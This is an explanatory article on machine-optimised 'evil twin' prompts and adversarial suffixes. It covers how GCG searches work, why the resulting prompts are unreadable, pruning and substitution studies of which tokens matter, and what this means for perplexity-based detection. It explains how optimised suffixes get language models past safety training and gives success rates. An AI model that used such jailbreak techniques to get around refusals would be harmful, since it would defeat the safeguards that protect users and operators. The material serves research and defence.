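# Meaning and grammar in machine-optimised prompts, and what they imply for detecting attacks

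## What are machine-optimised prompts, and how are meaning, grammar and perplexity measured in them?

A machine-optimised prompt is text that an algorithm has assembled to make a language model produce a chosen output. The algorithm tries combinations of words and word fragments and keeps the ones that make that output more likely. The result usually looks like gibberish, yet language models respond to it predictably. Researchers study these prompts partly because they reveal how language models process text, and partly because attackers can use them to get past a model's safety training.

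In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took the instruction "Describe the star formation process." and searched for a second prompt that would make Vicuna, an open chat model, answer in the same way. They found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". This prompt produces much the same range of answers as the original, and the match is closer than with the ordinary question "What leads to the creation of new stars?". George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* shows another of the team's pairs, about the risks of AI, in which the readable prompt and the garbled one both lead to an answer that begins "Sure, here are some issues with AI". Melamed and colleagues call the garbled prompt in such a pair an evil twin because it has much the same effect on the model as the original but people cannot read it.

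The star-formation twin contains "of stars" and "efect", which is one letter short of "effect", so it is not pure noise, but no part of it forms a sentence. It has some relation in meaning to the output and hardly any grammar. This combination affects how a defender might recognise such strings, and it is easy to misdescribe unless meaning, grammar and perplexity are treated separately.

### From next-token prediction to a search

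A language model reads text as tokens, units that may be whole words or parts of words. The Llama tokenizer that Melamed and colleagues worked with has 32,000 of them. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", to take an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely and "refrigerator" is not. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in view:

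$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i \mid p,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ is the text that follows it. In normal use the prompt is fixed and the model supplies the text. A prompt search fixes the text, which then bears the name target, and varies the prompt. It looks for the $p$ that minimises

$$-\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid p),$$

the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target given the prompt. The more probable the target, the smaller this number.

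Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used this objective with ten-token prompts. One target was "attack the body's own tissues." The prompt they found for it contains "autoimmune", "antibodies", stray punctuation and the non-word "arthyhatic", and it ends with "they".

Filling ten slots from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts, too many to try them all. The search also can't move gradually from one prompt to a better one. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* explains that an image pixel can change gradually from blue to red, but there is no gradual path from "pancake" to "rutabaga". Most of the studies in this field work around this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial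 Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In outline, GCG uses the model's gradients (the slopes of the loss) to estimate which single-token swaps look promising, computes the true loss for a sample of them, makes the best swap and repeats the process from the new string.

### Comparing two prompts by their answers

An evil twin has to reproduce a whole range of answers, since a chat model seldom gives the same one twice. Melamed and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a probability distribution over possible answers. They measure the distance from the original prompt $p^*$ to a candidate $p$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

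$$d_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\big]$$

To estimate the divergence, one samples answers $d$ from the original prompt and averages how much lower their log-probability is after the candidate prompt. The true divergence is zero only if the two prompts give identical distributions. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt for the search. The first term inside the brackets does not depend on the candidate, so the search can drop it, leaving the NLL of the sampled answers. The search for an evil twin is therefore the same as the earlier search, but with 100 targets instead of one.

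For the star-formation instruction, the appendix to the evil-twins paper gives these scores:

| Prompt | Origin | KL to the original |
|---|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4's suggestion | 0.7 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | search begun from a GPT-4 sentence | 4.4 |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | search begun from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 |
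| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4's suggestion | 13.2 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4's suggestion | 16.3 |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made its suggestions after reading Vicuna's answers. The scores are totals over a whole answer. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original instruction is about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original. Over an answer of a hundred tokens, each token is only about 4% less probable on average. With a score of 16.3, each would be about 15% less probable.

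The KL score measures how close a prompt's answers are to those produced by one particular instruction. A question can score worse and still produce good information in a different form, so the scores don't show that models prefer gibberish. Rakotonirina and colleagues come near to that conclusion when they write that several models are likelier to provide information about star formation after the twin than after the question about new stars. In the top row of the table, a readable paraphrase also beats both twins. Over 100 instructions, twins that began from a GPT-4 sentence came closer to the original than GPT-4's own suggestions in 92% of comparisons, while twins that began from arbitrary tokens did so in only 54%.

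The starting point matters for meaning too. The search that ended in "cation of stars" began from "What leads to the creation of new stars?", so some of the twin's vocabulary may be left over from that question. The twin that started from arbitrary tokens is better evidence. It lacks the word "stars", but it contains "stronom", which is most of "astronomy", along with "roduction", "material" and "formed". The search added those fragments because they made the answers more probable.

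### Why the results are unreadable

The objective measures only the probability of the target. A swap that turns a word into a fragment of Cyrillic therefore counts as an improvement if it makes the target slightly more probable, and a swap that repairs the grammar has to meet the same test. The search also changes one token at a time, which makes a garbled result more likely. Between "What leads to the creation of new stars?" and "Describe the star formation process." lie many intermediate strings, nearly all of them garbled, and the objective does not reward the search for returning to well-formed text.

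There may also be many good prompts, of which only a small fraction are readable. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies small models that predict sequences of zeros and ones, where one can try every prompt up to a given length. It reports many prompts with a KL divergence almost as low as the best one's, and more of them as the permitted length grows. If real vocabularies behave similarly, a search that doesn't select for readability will rarely stop at a readable prompt.

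Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to the search, a term that counts against prompts to which the model assigns low probability. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens and read somewhat better, but they matched the original better than the unpenalised prompts in only 30% of comparisons. In a second test, they excluded about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a body of English text. This removed the odd characters and kept the match about as good, but the prompts remained unreadable. For the instruction "Compare cats and dogs.", this version of the search produced "raz gli proportroyiest catsomi dogs descri".

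Part of the garbling comes from the tokenizer, which lets the search join word fragments. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, removed that possibility by training a model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search returned a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". The string is made up of whole words but is still ungrammatical. Tokenisation therefore causes the broken spelling in most published examples, but not the missing grammar.

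### Whole prompts and suffixes

Strings of this kind predate chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would mislead a model when placed before any text. Starting from repetitions of "the", their search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed before positive film reviews, the phrase cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had barred the search from using words of praise or blame, to avoid triggers as obvious as "amazing". Without such a restriction, a search may return words related in meaning to the target output, because they are an easy solution.

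A year later, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search for a benign purpose: to find out, without further training, what a model had already learned about sentiment. The search wrote the text between a film review and a blank for the model to fill. The best prompt it found for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a handwritten prompt built on "this movie was". Film reviewers do use the words "atmosphere" and "dialogue", but the five words together mean nothing.

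GCG followed in 2023, and its use to elicit harmful output made optimised prompts a security concern. It differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it considers swaps at every position at each step, whereas AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance. Zou and colleagues report that GCG had an 88% success rate at making Vicuna produce a specified harmful string, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. The evil-twins paper, whose conference version appeared in 2024, then applied GCG to ordinary, harmless instructions.

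These studies differ in how much of the prompt they optimise. Rakotonirina and colleagues, like Melamed and colleagues, optimise the whole prompt. The model sees nothing else of substance, so the optimised tokens must be what steers it towards star formation or autoimmune disease. Zou and colleagues leave a readable request intact and append an adversarial suffix, a string optimised to stop the model from refusing. They optimise the suffix only to make the model begin its answer by agreeing and repeating the request, because they expect a model that begins this way to continue complying.

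In a suffix attack, the request already supplies the topic. The suffix has to shift the model from refusal to agreement, and it could conceivably do so without any words related to that topic, so a finding about topical words in whole prompts may not apply to suffixes. Detection also differs between the two, because a suffix attack starts with a normal sentence, while a whole optimised prompt is unreadable throughout.

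### Perplexity and next-token entropy

NLL plays two roles in this field. The search makes the NLL of the target small. A detector computes the NLL of the prompt, a quantity that the plain search leaves free. For token $x_i$ in a prompt of $N$ tokens it is

$$\ell_i=-\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is the exponential of its mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\Big)$$

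Suppose that a model reads "The pond is blue" as four tokens and gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| pond | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| blue | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The mean NLL is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if every token had been one of ten equally likely options. If the last word is instead "refrigerator", with a probability of 0.00001, its NLL is 11.51, the mean rises to 4.61, and the perplexity becomes 100. One improbable token out of four has multiplied the perplexity by ten. In a text of a hundred tokens, the same substitution would raise it by less than 10%, so the effect of one improbable token depends heavily on how many tokens are averaged.

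Next-token entropy describes the prediction before the next token is known:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\ln P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If only four continuations were possible and all were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39. If one of them had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it would be 0.17.

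In the pond example, the entropy at the fourth position is the same whether "blue" or "refrigerator" follows, because it depends only on the model's prediction before that token, but the NLL differs. Entropy is the average NLL that would result if tokens followed the model's predicted probabilities. A high NLL after a low-entropy prediction means that the model had put most of the probability on a few other tokens, while the same NLL after a high-entropy prediction may mean only that many continuations were possible.

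Both measures depend on the model as much as on the text. A string that is very improbable under one model may be fairly probable under another that was trained on more program code or more Russian.

### Grammar, topic and predictability

Descriptions of optimised prompts as "nonsense" tend to run three properties together. A string may be grammatical, which depends on its form. It may be topically related to the output, which depends on what its words mean. And it may be predictable to a model, which is what perplexity measures. In ordinary writing the three usually go together, but any of them can occur alone. Take an explanation of star formation as the intended output:

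| String | Grammatical | On topic | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven polite anvils forgave the soup. | yes | no | no |
| nebula hydrogen of collapse gravity ignite star | no | yes | no |
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 | no | no | yes |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | no | partly | no |

Linguists have long insisted on the gap between the first property and the third. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957, was an improbable sentence that English speakers nevertheless recognised as well formed. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the point a mathematical form. They write the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ that it might express and over whether the writer has expressed them grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

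$$P(s)=\sum_{m,\,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

An ungrammatical string can therefore have a higher probability than a grammatical one if its likely message is common enough. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Hu and colleagues then measured how well probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When two sentences differed in a single grammatical detail, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When all the sentences were pooled, the separation was poor. The AUROC, here the chance that a random grammatical sentence ranks above a random ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 0.5. The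 pooled result is the relevant one for a detector, because it has no corrected version of a suspicious prompt for comparison.

Grammar leaves its own trace in models' internal activations. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) points out that word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge all affect a string's probability, so it examines the activations of 25 models instead. A simple classifier, which uses only the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, could tell the two apart, and those other factors did not fully explain its success. Much of the paper's material consists of sentences that are almost grammatical, such as those with a verb that disagrees with its subject, whereas evil twins are much further from being grammatical.

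Researchers mostly measure grammar in optimised prompts indirectly. One way is to check whether neighbouring tokens ever occur side by side in real text. Most of the neighbouring pairs in Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts never appear in the Pile, the large text collection on which their main model was trained. Another way is to shuffle the tokens and see whether the output changes. This tests whether token order affects the output, but not whether that order is grammatical.

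Researchers usually measure how related words are in meaning by using embeddings, lists of numbers that place each word in a space where "apple" is nearer to "pear" than to "ballet". Words that are close together in this space appear in similar contexts. Distance does not measure how words would combine in a sentence, so a prompt can score well on relatedness even when its words have no grammatical relation to each other.

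## Which tokens in an optimised prompt do the work?

A model may depend on some parts of a garbled prompt more than others. The simplest test is to delete a token, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Rakotonirina and colleagues did this systematically in a study presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025. They could remove about a fifth of the tokens in their optimised prompts without changing the output, but almost never the last token. When they applied the same test to ordinary English text, they could remove a much larger share of the tokens.

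### Prompts with an exact output

The study used six models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose training data are public. Its main results come from Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers took 25,000 random passages from English Wikipedia, each 35 to 80 words long, and had the model continue them. The model always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so a given prompt always produced the same text. They dropped continuations shorter than four tokens. They also dropped those that closely matched the real article, because the model might have memorised them. About 5,000 passages remained.

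For each of these continuations, a variant of GCG searched for a ten-token prompt that would make the model produce exactly the same words. Each search ran for at most 50 rounds, and the researchers discarded any prompt that did not reproduce the continuation exactly. Such searches are slow on a large model, and the final set for Pythia-6.9B has 208 cases. Each case consists of a Wikipedia passage (39.3 tokens on average), an optimised prompt and the continuation that both produce (8.4 tokens on average). The researchers chose ten tokens as a compromise, because shorter prompts usually failed to produce the continuation and longer ones mostly gained useless tokens.

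### Greedy pruning

Exact reproduction makes a deletion easy to score, since the output either stays the same or does not. The pruning procedure works as follows:

1. Delete each of the ten tokens in turn, which gives ten prompts of nine tokens.
2. Run the model on all ten and look for those that still produce the original continuation.
3. Continue from one that does, choosing at random if there are several.
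4. Repeat with the shorter prompt, and stop when every further deletion changes the output or only one token is left.

One of the prompts contains "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat", a character that does not display, "embry" and an opening quotation mark. It makes Pythia-6.9B write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Pruning removes "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the undisplayed character. The remaining five tokens, "pulls Ryan critics embry" and the quotation mark, still produce the whole sentence.

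Of the 208 prompts, 73.2% could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 tokens on average. Across all the prompts, that is 1.9 tokens in ten, or about 20%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the procedure stops when no single token can be deleted, even if two could be deleted together. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute the prunable tokens to the design of the search, which has to fill a fixed number of slots.

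Non-linguistic tokens were about twice as likely to be prunable as language-like ones, but more than two thirds of them were needed. The researchers counted digits, punctuation, fragments of code and characters from outside the basic Latin set as non-linguistic, and all other tokens as language-like. Non-linguistic tokens made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens and 24.1% of those that stayed. We can calculate from these figures that pruning removed about 31% of the non-linguistic tokens and 14% of the language-like ones. Over half of the pruned tokens were language-like, and these tended to be word fragments or function words such as "was", "for" and "the". Verbs, nouns and adjectives such as "led", "King" and "British" tended to stay.

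Some of the tokens that survive pruning are key tokens, which can be replaced with only a few alternatives. Others are filler tokens, which can be replaced with many unrelated tokens but not removed.

### The last token

The final token was almost never removed, and the tokens just before it were also harder to remove than earlier ones. This is partly because models of this type predict the first word of their output from their internal state at the last position of the prompt. The last token is the direct input at that position, whereas earlier tokens can affect the state there only through attention, which carries information from one position to another.

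The last token also fits with the output better than most neighbouring tokens in the prompt fit with each other. Most bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) inside the optimised prompts never occur in the Pile. But Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the bigrams formed by the last token of each prompt and the first token of its continuation have nearly the same frequencies in the Pile as bigrams inside the Wikipedia passages.

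For example, a prompt that ends in "metropolitan" leads to a continuation that starts with "area", and one that ends in "Legacy" leads to "Award for his contributions to education." The prompt for the film review ends in an opening quotation mark. The Wikipedia passage it replaces ends in the same mark, after the words "Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote,".

Bigram counts cover only two tokens at a time, so they cannot show that the last token determines the rest of the sentence. "Metropolitan" makes "area" likely, but it doesn't explain why the model adds that the area "was still in its infancy". That part must come from the earlier tokens. The researchers had expected those tokens to act as loose keywords, but shuffling them also changed the output.

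### Ordinary text can lose even more

Optimised prompts contain a smaller share of tokens that have no effect on the output than the original Wikipedia passages do, at a fifth compared with 61%. Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the passages in the same way as the prompts and could shorten more than 99.5% of them. The passages lost an average of 23.8 of their 39.0 tokens.

The deletions affected nearby context as well as distant context, and 95% of the passages lost at least one of their last ten tokens. One passage ends with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continues "of which would come from the Treasury." It gives the same continuation when the ending is pruned to "appealed to additional funding, a third". Some pruned passages keep their basic structure, but many become telegraphic lists of words that look rather like optimised prompts. The last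 token was again the hardest to remove, by an even wider margin than in the optimised prompts.

The figures of 61% and 20% are not directly comparable. A 39-token passage repeats and elaborates, and was written for readers, not to produce one particular continuation. A ten-token prompt has much less room for redundancy. Even after pruning, the passages had about 15 tokens, 50% more than a complete optimised prompt. The optimised prompts are therefore compact by comparison, and having removable tokens doesn't distinguish them from normal writing.

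*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) had earlier found the same tolerance in other systems, including models that answer questions about images. The study repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The questions often shrank to a few words that made no sense to people, with little or no loss in the model's confidence.

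### Why other tests find fragile prompts

Two earlier studies seem to contradict the pruning results. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts for the Llama 2 and Vicuna families of chat models. When they deleted or replaced one token at random, over 70% of the successful prompts stopped producing their target. With two or more changes, over 90% failed.

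Most optimised prompts contain at least one token that can be removed, but deleting a random token usually breaks them. These results differ mostly because of how the researchers chose the token. Greedy pruning tries every token and counts a prompt as shortenable if any one of them can be removed, whereas random deletion tries only one. If about a fifth of the tokens in a Pythia prompt are prunable, a random deletion should break roughly four prompts in five, which is in line with what Cherepanova and Zou found on other models.

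Cherepanova and Zou also found that stripping all punctuation disabled 97% of the prompts, and they suggest it as a simple defence. This does not show that punctuation is especially important, because changing any two tokens already disables more than 90% of the prompts, and prompts for the Llama models usually contain so much punctuation that stripping it removes several tokens.

In the evil-twins paper, Melamed and colleagues rejected their initial hypothesis that a few related words in an optimised prompt drive the output and the model can do without the rest. They replaced single tokens among the first six positions with a placeholder for unknown text and measured the change in KL divergence. The change was generally larger for optimised prompts than for the natural originals, and in several models very few tokens could be replaced without any effect.

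This test is stricter than pruning in two ways. The placeholder leaves a foreign token in the prompt, whereas pruning closes the gap. KL divergence also registers changes too small to alter the greedy output. If removing a token lowers the probability of the next word from 0.9 to 0.6, that word is still the most probable, so the pruning test records no change, but the divergence rises. A prunable token may therefore still affect the model's predictions, even though removing it leaves a particular output intact.

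### Influence scores

In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues combined deletion with the finer measure. They define the influence of token $i$ in a prompt $p$ as

$$s_i=d_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{-i}),$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without that token. A high score means that the typical continuations of the full prompt become much less probable once the token is gone. They computed these scores for prompts from 17 open models and from their own model of children's stories, and ranked the tokens in each prompt from most to least influential.

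In both optimised and natural prompts, the first-ranked token had far more influence than any other, and tokens further down the ranking had little. The following examples come from the story model (the first two rows) and from Pythia-1.4B:

| Prompt | Most influential | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | full stop (14.80) | Tom (7.65) | played (2.13) |
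| Its optimised twin, "Bee Squeak Dickie … glanced dancers." | full stop (16.23) | Bee (2.75) | dancers (0.74) |
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | full stop (4.00) | Construct (2.04) | book (1.74) |
| Its optimised twin, which ends in "OKnote?)." | "?)." (3.68) | URL (2.65) | ":**" (0.77) |

If the logarithms are natural, deleting the full stop from the "Bee Squeak" prompt makes a typical continuation about ten million times less probable, while deleting "dancers" only halves the probability. The full stop probably matters so much because the model starts a new sentence after it. Without it, the model first has to finish the old sentence, so continuations that open with a new sentence become extremely improbable.

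Melamed and colleagues also used software to label each token's part of speech. In the base models, which had no further training as chat assistants, punctuation was the largest group among first-ranked tokens. Nouns were the largest group at all other ranks, and at every rank in the chat versions. Natural prompts depended similarly on punctuation and nouns. The labels may be unreliable, because the software relies on grammatical context that garbled text lacks, and many tokens in the open models are only pieces of words. The story model avoids the second problem because its vocabulary is made up of whole words.

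Punctuation thus looks decisive in this study, whereas in Rakotonirina and colleagues' it was among the tokens most often pruned. The position of the punctuation may explain the difference. In all four prompts in the table, the top-ranked mark comes at the end, where the last-token effect applies. The only mark listed from mid-prompt, ":**", has a much lower score, and other marks in the middle may be removable. Position may also explain why punctuation is less dominant in chat models. Chat software normally inserts a marker between the user's text and the answer, so the final full stop no longer comes right before the output.

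Punctuation may also matter because models seem to store information about the preceding text there. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's internal state at a single token. This worked best at punctuation marks and words such as "the", and worst at nouns. However, deleting all punctuation from exam questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B only from 43.0% to 41.9%. The role of punctuation also varies between models. According to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), the internal states at full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for answering questions in some layers of GPT-2, but in no layer of Google's Gemma.

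### Rare tokens

Optimised prompts also contained more tokens that are rare in the model's training text than natural prompts did. Melamed and colleagues could check this for the story model and Pythia-1.4B, whose training texts they had, and it held for both.

They also measured how evenly each group of prompts uses its vocabulary. If a collection of prompts contains $K$ different tokens and a share $q_v$ of all its tokens are token $v$, its normalised entropy is

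$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_v q_v \ln q_v}{\ln K}.$$

This quantity describes a whole collection of prompts, unlike next-token entropy, which describes a single prediction. It equals 1 if all tokens occur equally often. If a text uses four different tokens, and one makes up 97% of it and the others 1% each, the value is 0.12. Natural language is uneven because a few words, such as "the", recur very often.

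| Model | Natural prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Story model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Tokens in the optimised prompts are spread more evenly, as one would expect if the search did little to favour common words. Melamed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model has seen rare tokens less often in training, so these may have irregular effects that give the search a stronger signal. The two explanations could both be true, and the frequency counts don't show whether either is. The counts also don't show that the rare tokens are the influential ones, because they include every token in the prompts, influential or not.

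Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, tested what happens when the search does have a reason to favour ordinary text. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(q\mid a)\propto P(a\mid q)\,P(q).$$

The usual search maximises only the first factor, the probability of the answer. The second factor is the probability of the question itself, which is very small for a string of rare tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues started from a question that a model had generated backwards from the answer, then made small random edits and accepted or rejected each one according to both factors. On 371 question-answer pairs, the resulting prompts were more fluent than those of any search method they compared, and made the answer only slightly less probable than the real question did. Many of GCG's prompts made the answer far more probable than the real question did, but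 they had almost no fluency. In this setting, rare tokens raised the answer's probability above the level the real question achieved, but a prompt could come close to the real question's level without them. The model was small (one billion parameters), and the researchers had trained it further on questions of the same kind.

### Successful searches on small models

The share of prunable tokens varies considerably between the six models. The percentages of tokens below follow from the averages that Rakotonirina and colleagues report:

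| Model | Optimised prompts | Could be shortened | Share of tokens removed | Share removed from natural passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 19% | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 29% | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 12% | 61% |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 12% | 62% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 4% | 54% |

The figure of one token in five therefore applies only to Pythia-6.9B. The share rises with size among the Pythia models but not between the two OLMo base models, so there is no clear trend to extrapolate to larger systems. The largest model in the study has 12 billion parameters, and the open models that Melamed and colleagues tested have at most three billion.

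OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version of OLMo-7B trained further to follow instructions, was the exception, with only 27% of its optimised prompts able to lose a token. Natural passages were nearly as prunable for it as for the other models, so the extra training did not make it dependent on every word it reads. Perhaps this model is harder to steer towards an exact text, so a successful ten-token prompt needs all its tokens. The difference matters for security because the chatbots that attackers target have had this kind of training, and OLMo-7B-Instruct is the only model in the study that has.

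All these results come from successful searches. Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only prompts that reproduced their target word for word. Melamed and colleagues discarded twins that were too far from the original, which left 2,043 of 5,000 prompts for the story model and between 532 and 1,156 of 1,200 for each open model. This selection favours easy targets. Cherepanova and Zou got Vicuna to produce 91% of targets of up to ten tokens but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22. The continuations in the pruning study average 8.4 tokens, so a prompt that had to produce a whole paragraph might have fewer unneeded tokens.

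## How closely is the meaning of the prompt tied to the output?

Deleting a token shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether its meaning matters. The output might depend on the word "creditors" because it brings up debt, or only because something has to fill that position. Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. The meaning of "creditors" probably matters if only a few similar words can replace it without changing the output, and probably doesn't if hundreds of unrelated tokens work equally well.

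### The replacement test

The researchers replaced the token at each position in the pruned prompts with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They compared the new continuation with the original one using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share. Identical texts score 1. They counted a score below 0.2 as a strong effect and any other score below 1 as a moderate one.

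The prompt "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" makes Pythia-6.9B write "to sell it to pay off her debts." With "Im" in place of "Anne", the model writes "to sell it to a wealthy collector", which scores 0.32. With a pair of brackets in place of "creditors", it writes "to take a break from her work and go for a walk", which scores 0.02. Replacing "creditors" removes the debts and the sale, while "her" stays as long as "Anne" does. But prompt words and output words do not match one to one, since replacing "Anne" also removes the debts even though "creditors" is still in the prompt.

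At every position, most swaps had a strong effect on the output, and at the last position almost all of them did. At the other positions, a minority of swaps left the output unchanged. For example, one prompt that begins "tables Its 590 chapel wide" produces "marble floor is the largest in the world", and it produces the same sentence when "app" replaces "tables".

The substitutes that leave the whole continuation unchanged form a token's equivalent set. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that 76.4% of tokens have at least one substitute. The average is 302.8, but half of the tokens have 15 or fewer:

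| Type of token | Mean number of substitutes | Median | Share with more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 302.8 | 15 | not given |
| Language-like | 237.6 | 9 | 34% |
| Non-linguistic | 512.1 | 73.5 | 55% |

The mean is so much higher than the median because some tokens have very large sets. The median of 15 substitutes out of 10,000 candidates describes a typical token better. At that rate, replacing a token with a frequent token picked at random has about a one in 670 chance of leaving the output unchanged. Most substitutions therefore change the output, even though most tokens have at least one substitute that doesn't.

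Key tokens have small equivalent sets, and filler tokens have large ones. The researchers use a cutoff of 50 substitutes to colour the tokens in their examples, but set sizes vary continuously, with no break at 50. Digits, punctuation and code fragments tend to have more substitutes than words do, but 45% of them have 50 or fewer and so count as key tokens.

### What the substitutes have in common

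Rakotonirina and colleagues used FastText word embeddings to measure how similar each token is to its substitutes and how similar the substitutes are to one another. They left out the non-linguistic tokens, for which embeddings are unreliable.

Small sets were coherent in meaning on average. "Iran" can replace "Tehran", and "Irish" can replace "Ireland". Other pairs are less close in meaning, such as "then" for "before" or "subsequently" for "change". The substitutes for "forming" include "meeting", "leaving" and "remaining", which share a grammatical ending more than a meaning. FastText builds its embeddings partly from sequences of letters, so words with the same ending or stem may score as similar for that reason alone.

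Large sets of substitutes mostly contain unrelated tokens, partly because no word has hundreds of near-synonyms among 10,000 tokens. The result for small sets is more informative, because five substitutes could easily have been random.

The most common members of the large sets are numbers, word fragments and names such as "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith". The researchers suspect that some positions need a number or a surname, but not a particular one. If they are right, the model uses the meaning of some filler tokens, but only a very general meaning. The evidence is thin, since even the most common members appear in only about a tenth of the large sets.

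Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same test on the pruned Wikipedia passages and found the same pattern: key tokens had a few related substitutes, while fillers had many unrelated ones. They also report similar results for the other five models. The pattern therefore seems to reflect how these models process text in general, whether or not it is garbled.

According to the paper's abstract, key tokens "tend to have at least a loose semantic relation with the generation" (the output). The equivalent sets alone cannot establish this, because the researchers compared substitutes with each other and not with the output. A token could have a precise meaning for the model and still be unrelated to the topic of the output. The evidence for a link with the output comes from two other parts of the study.

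### Swaps that change one word of the output

Sometimes replacing one word of the prompt changes only one word of the continuation. The prompt "fecture Phoenix Latinoamous]]. effectively" makes the model write "making it the largest city in Arizona." If "Toronto" replaces "Phoenix", the model writes "making it the largest city in Canada", which is true of Toronto. The model seems to treat "Phoenix" as the name of a city and look up where that city is, even though the words around it make no sense.

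Two other examples are similar. Replacing "feather" with "bands" in one prompt changes "as if they were a single bird" to "as if they were a single band" in the output. Replacing "mushrooms" with "face" in another changes a remark about the mushroom's colour to one about the face's.

Linguists call a text compositional if the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts. To check whether the three examples are typical, Rakotonirina and colleagues compared word embeddings in the cases where swapping a prompt token changed one word of the output. These cases made up about 3% of all replacements. If the swaps work through meaning, the new prompt token should be closer to the new output word than to the old one, as "Toronto" is closer to "Canada" than to "Arizona". The original prompt token should be closer to the old output word.

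The new token was closer to the new output word in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. The second figure is a baseline: both would be high if the new output words were more common or more general, and therefore closer to everything. The gap of 11 percentage points suggests that the meaning of the new token affects which word appears.

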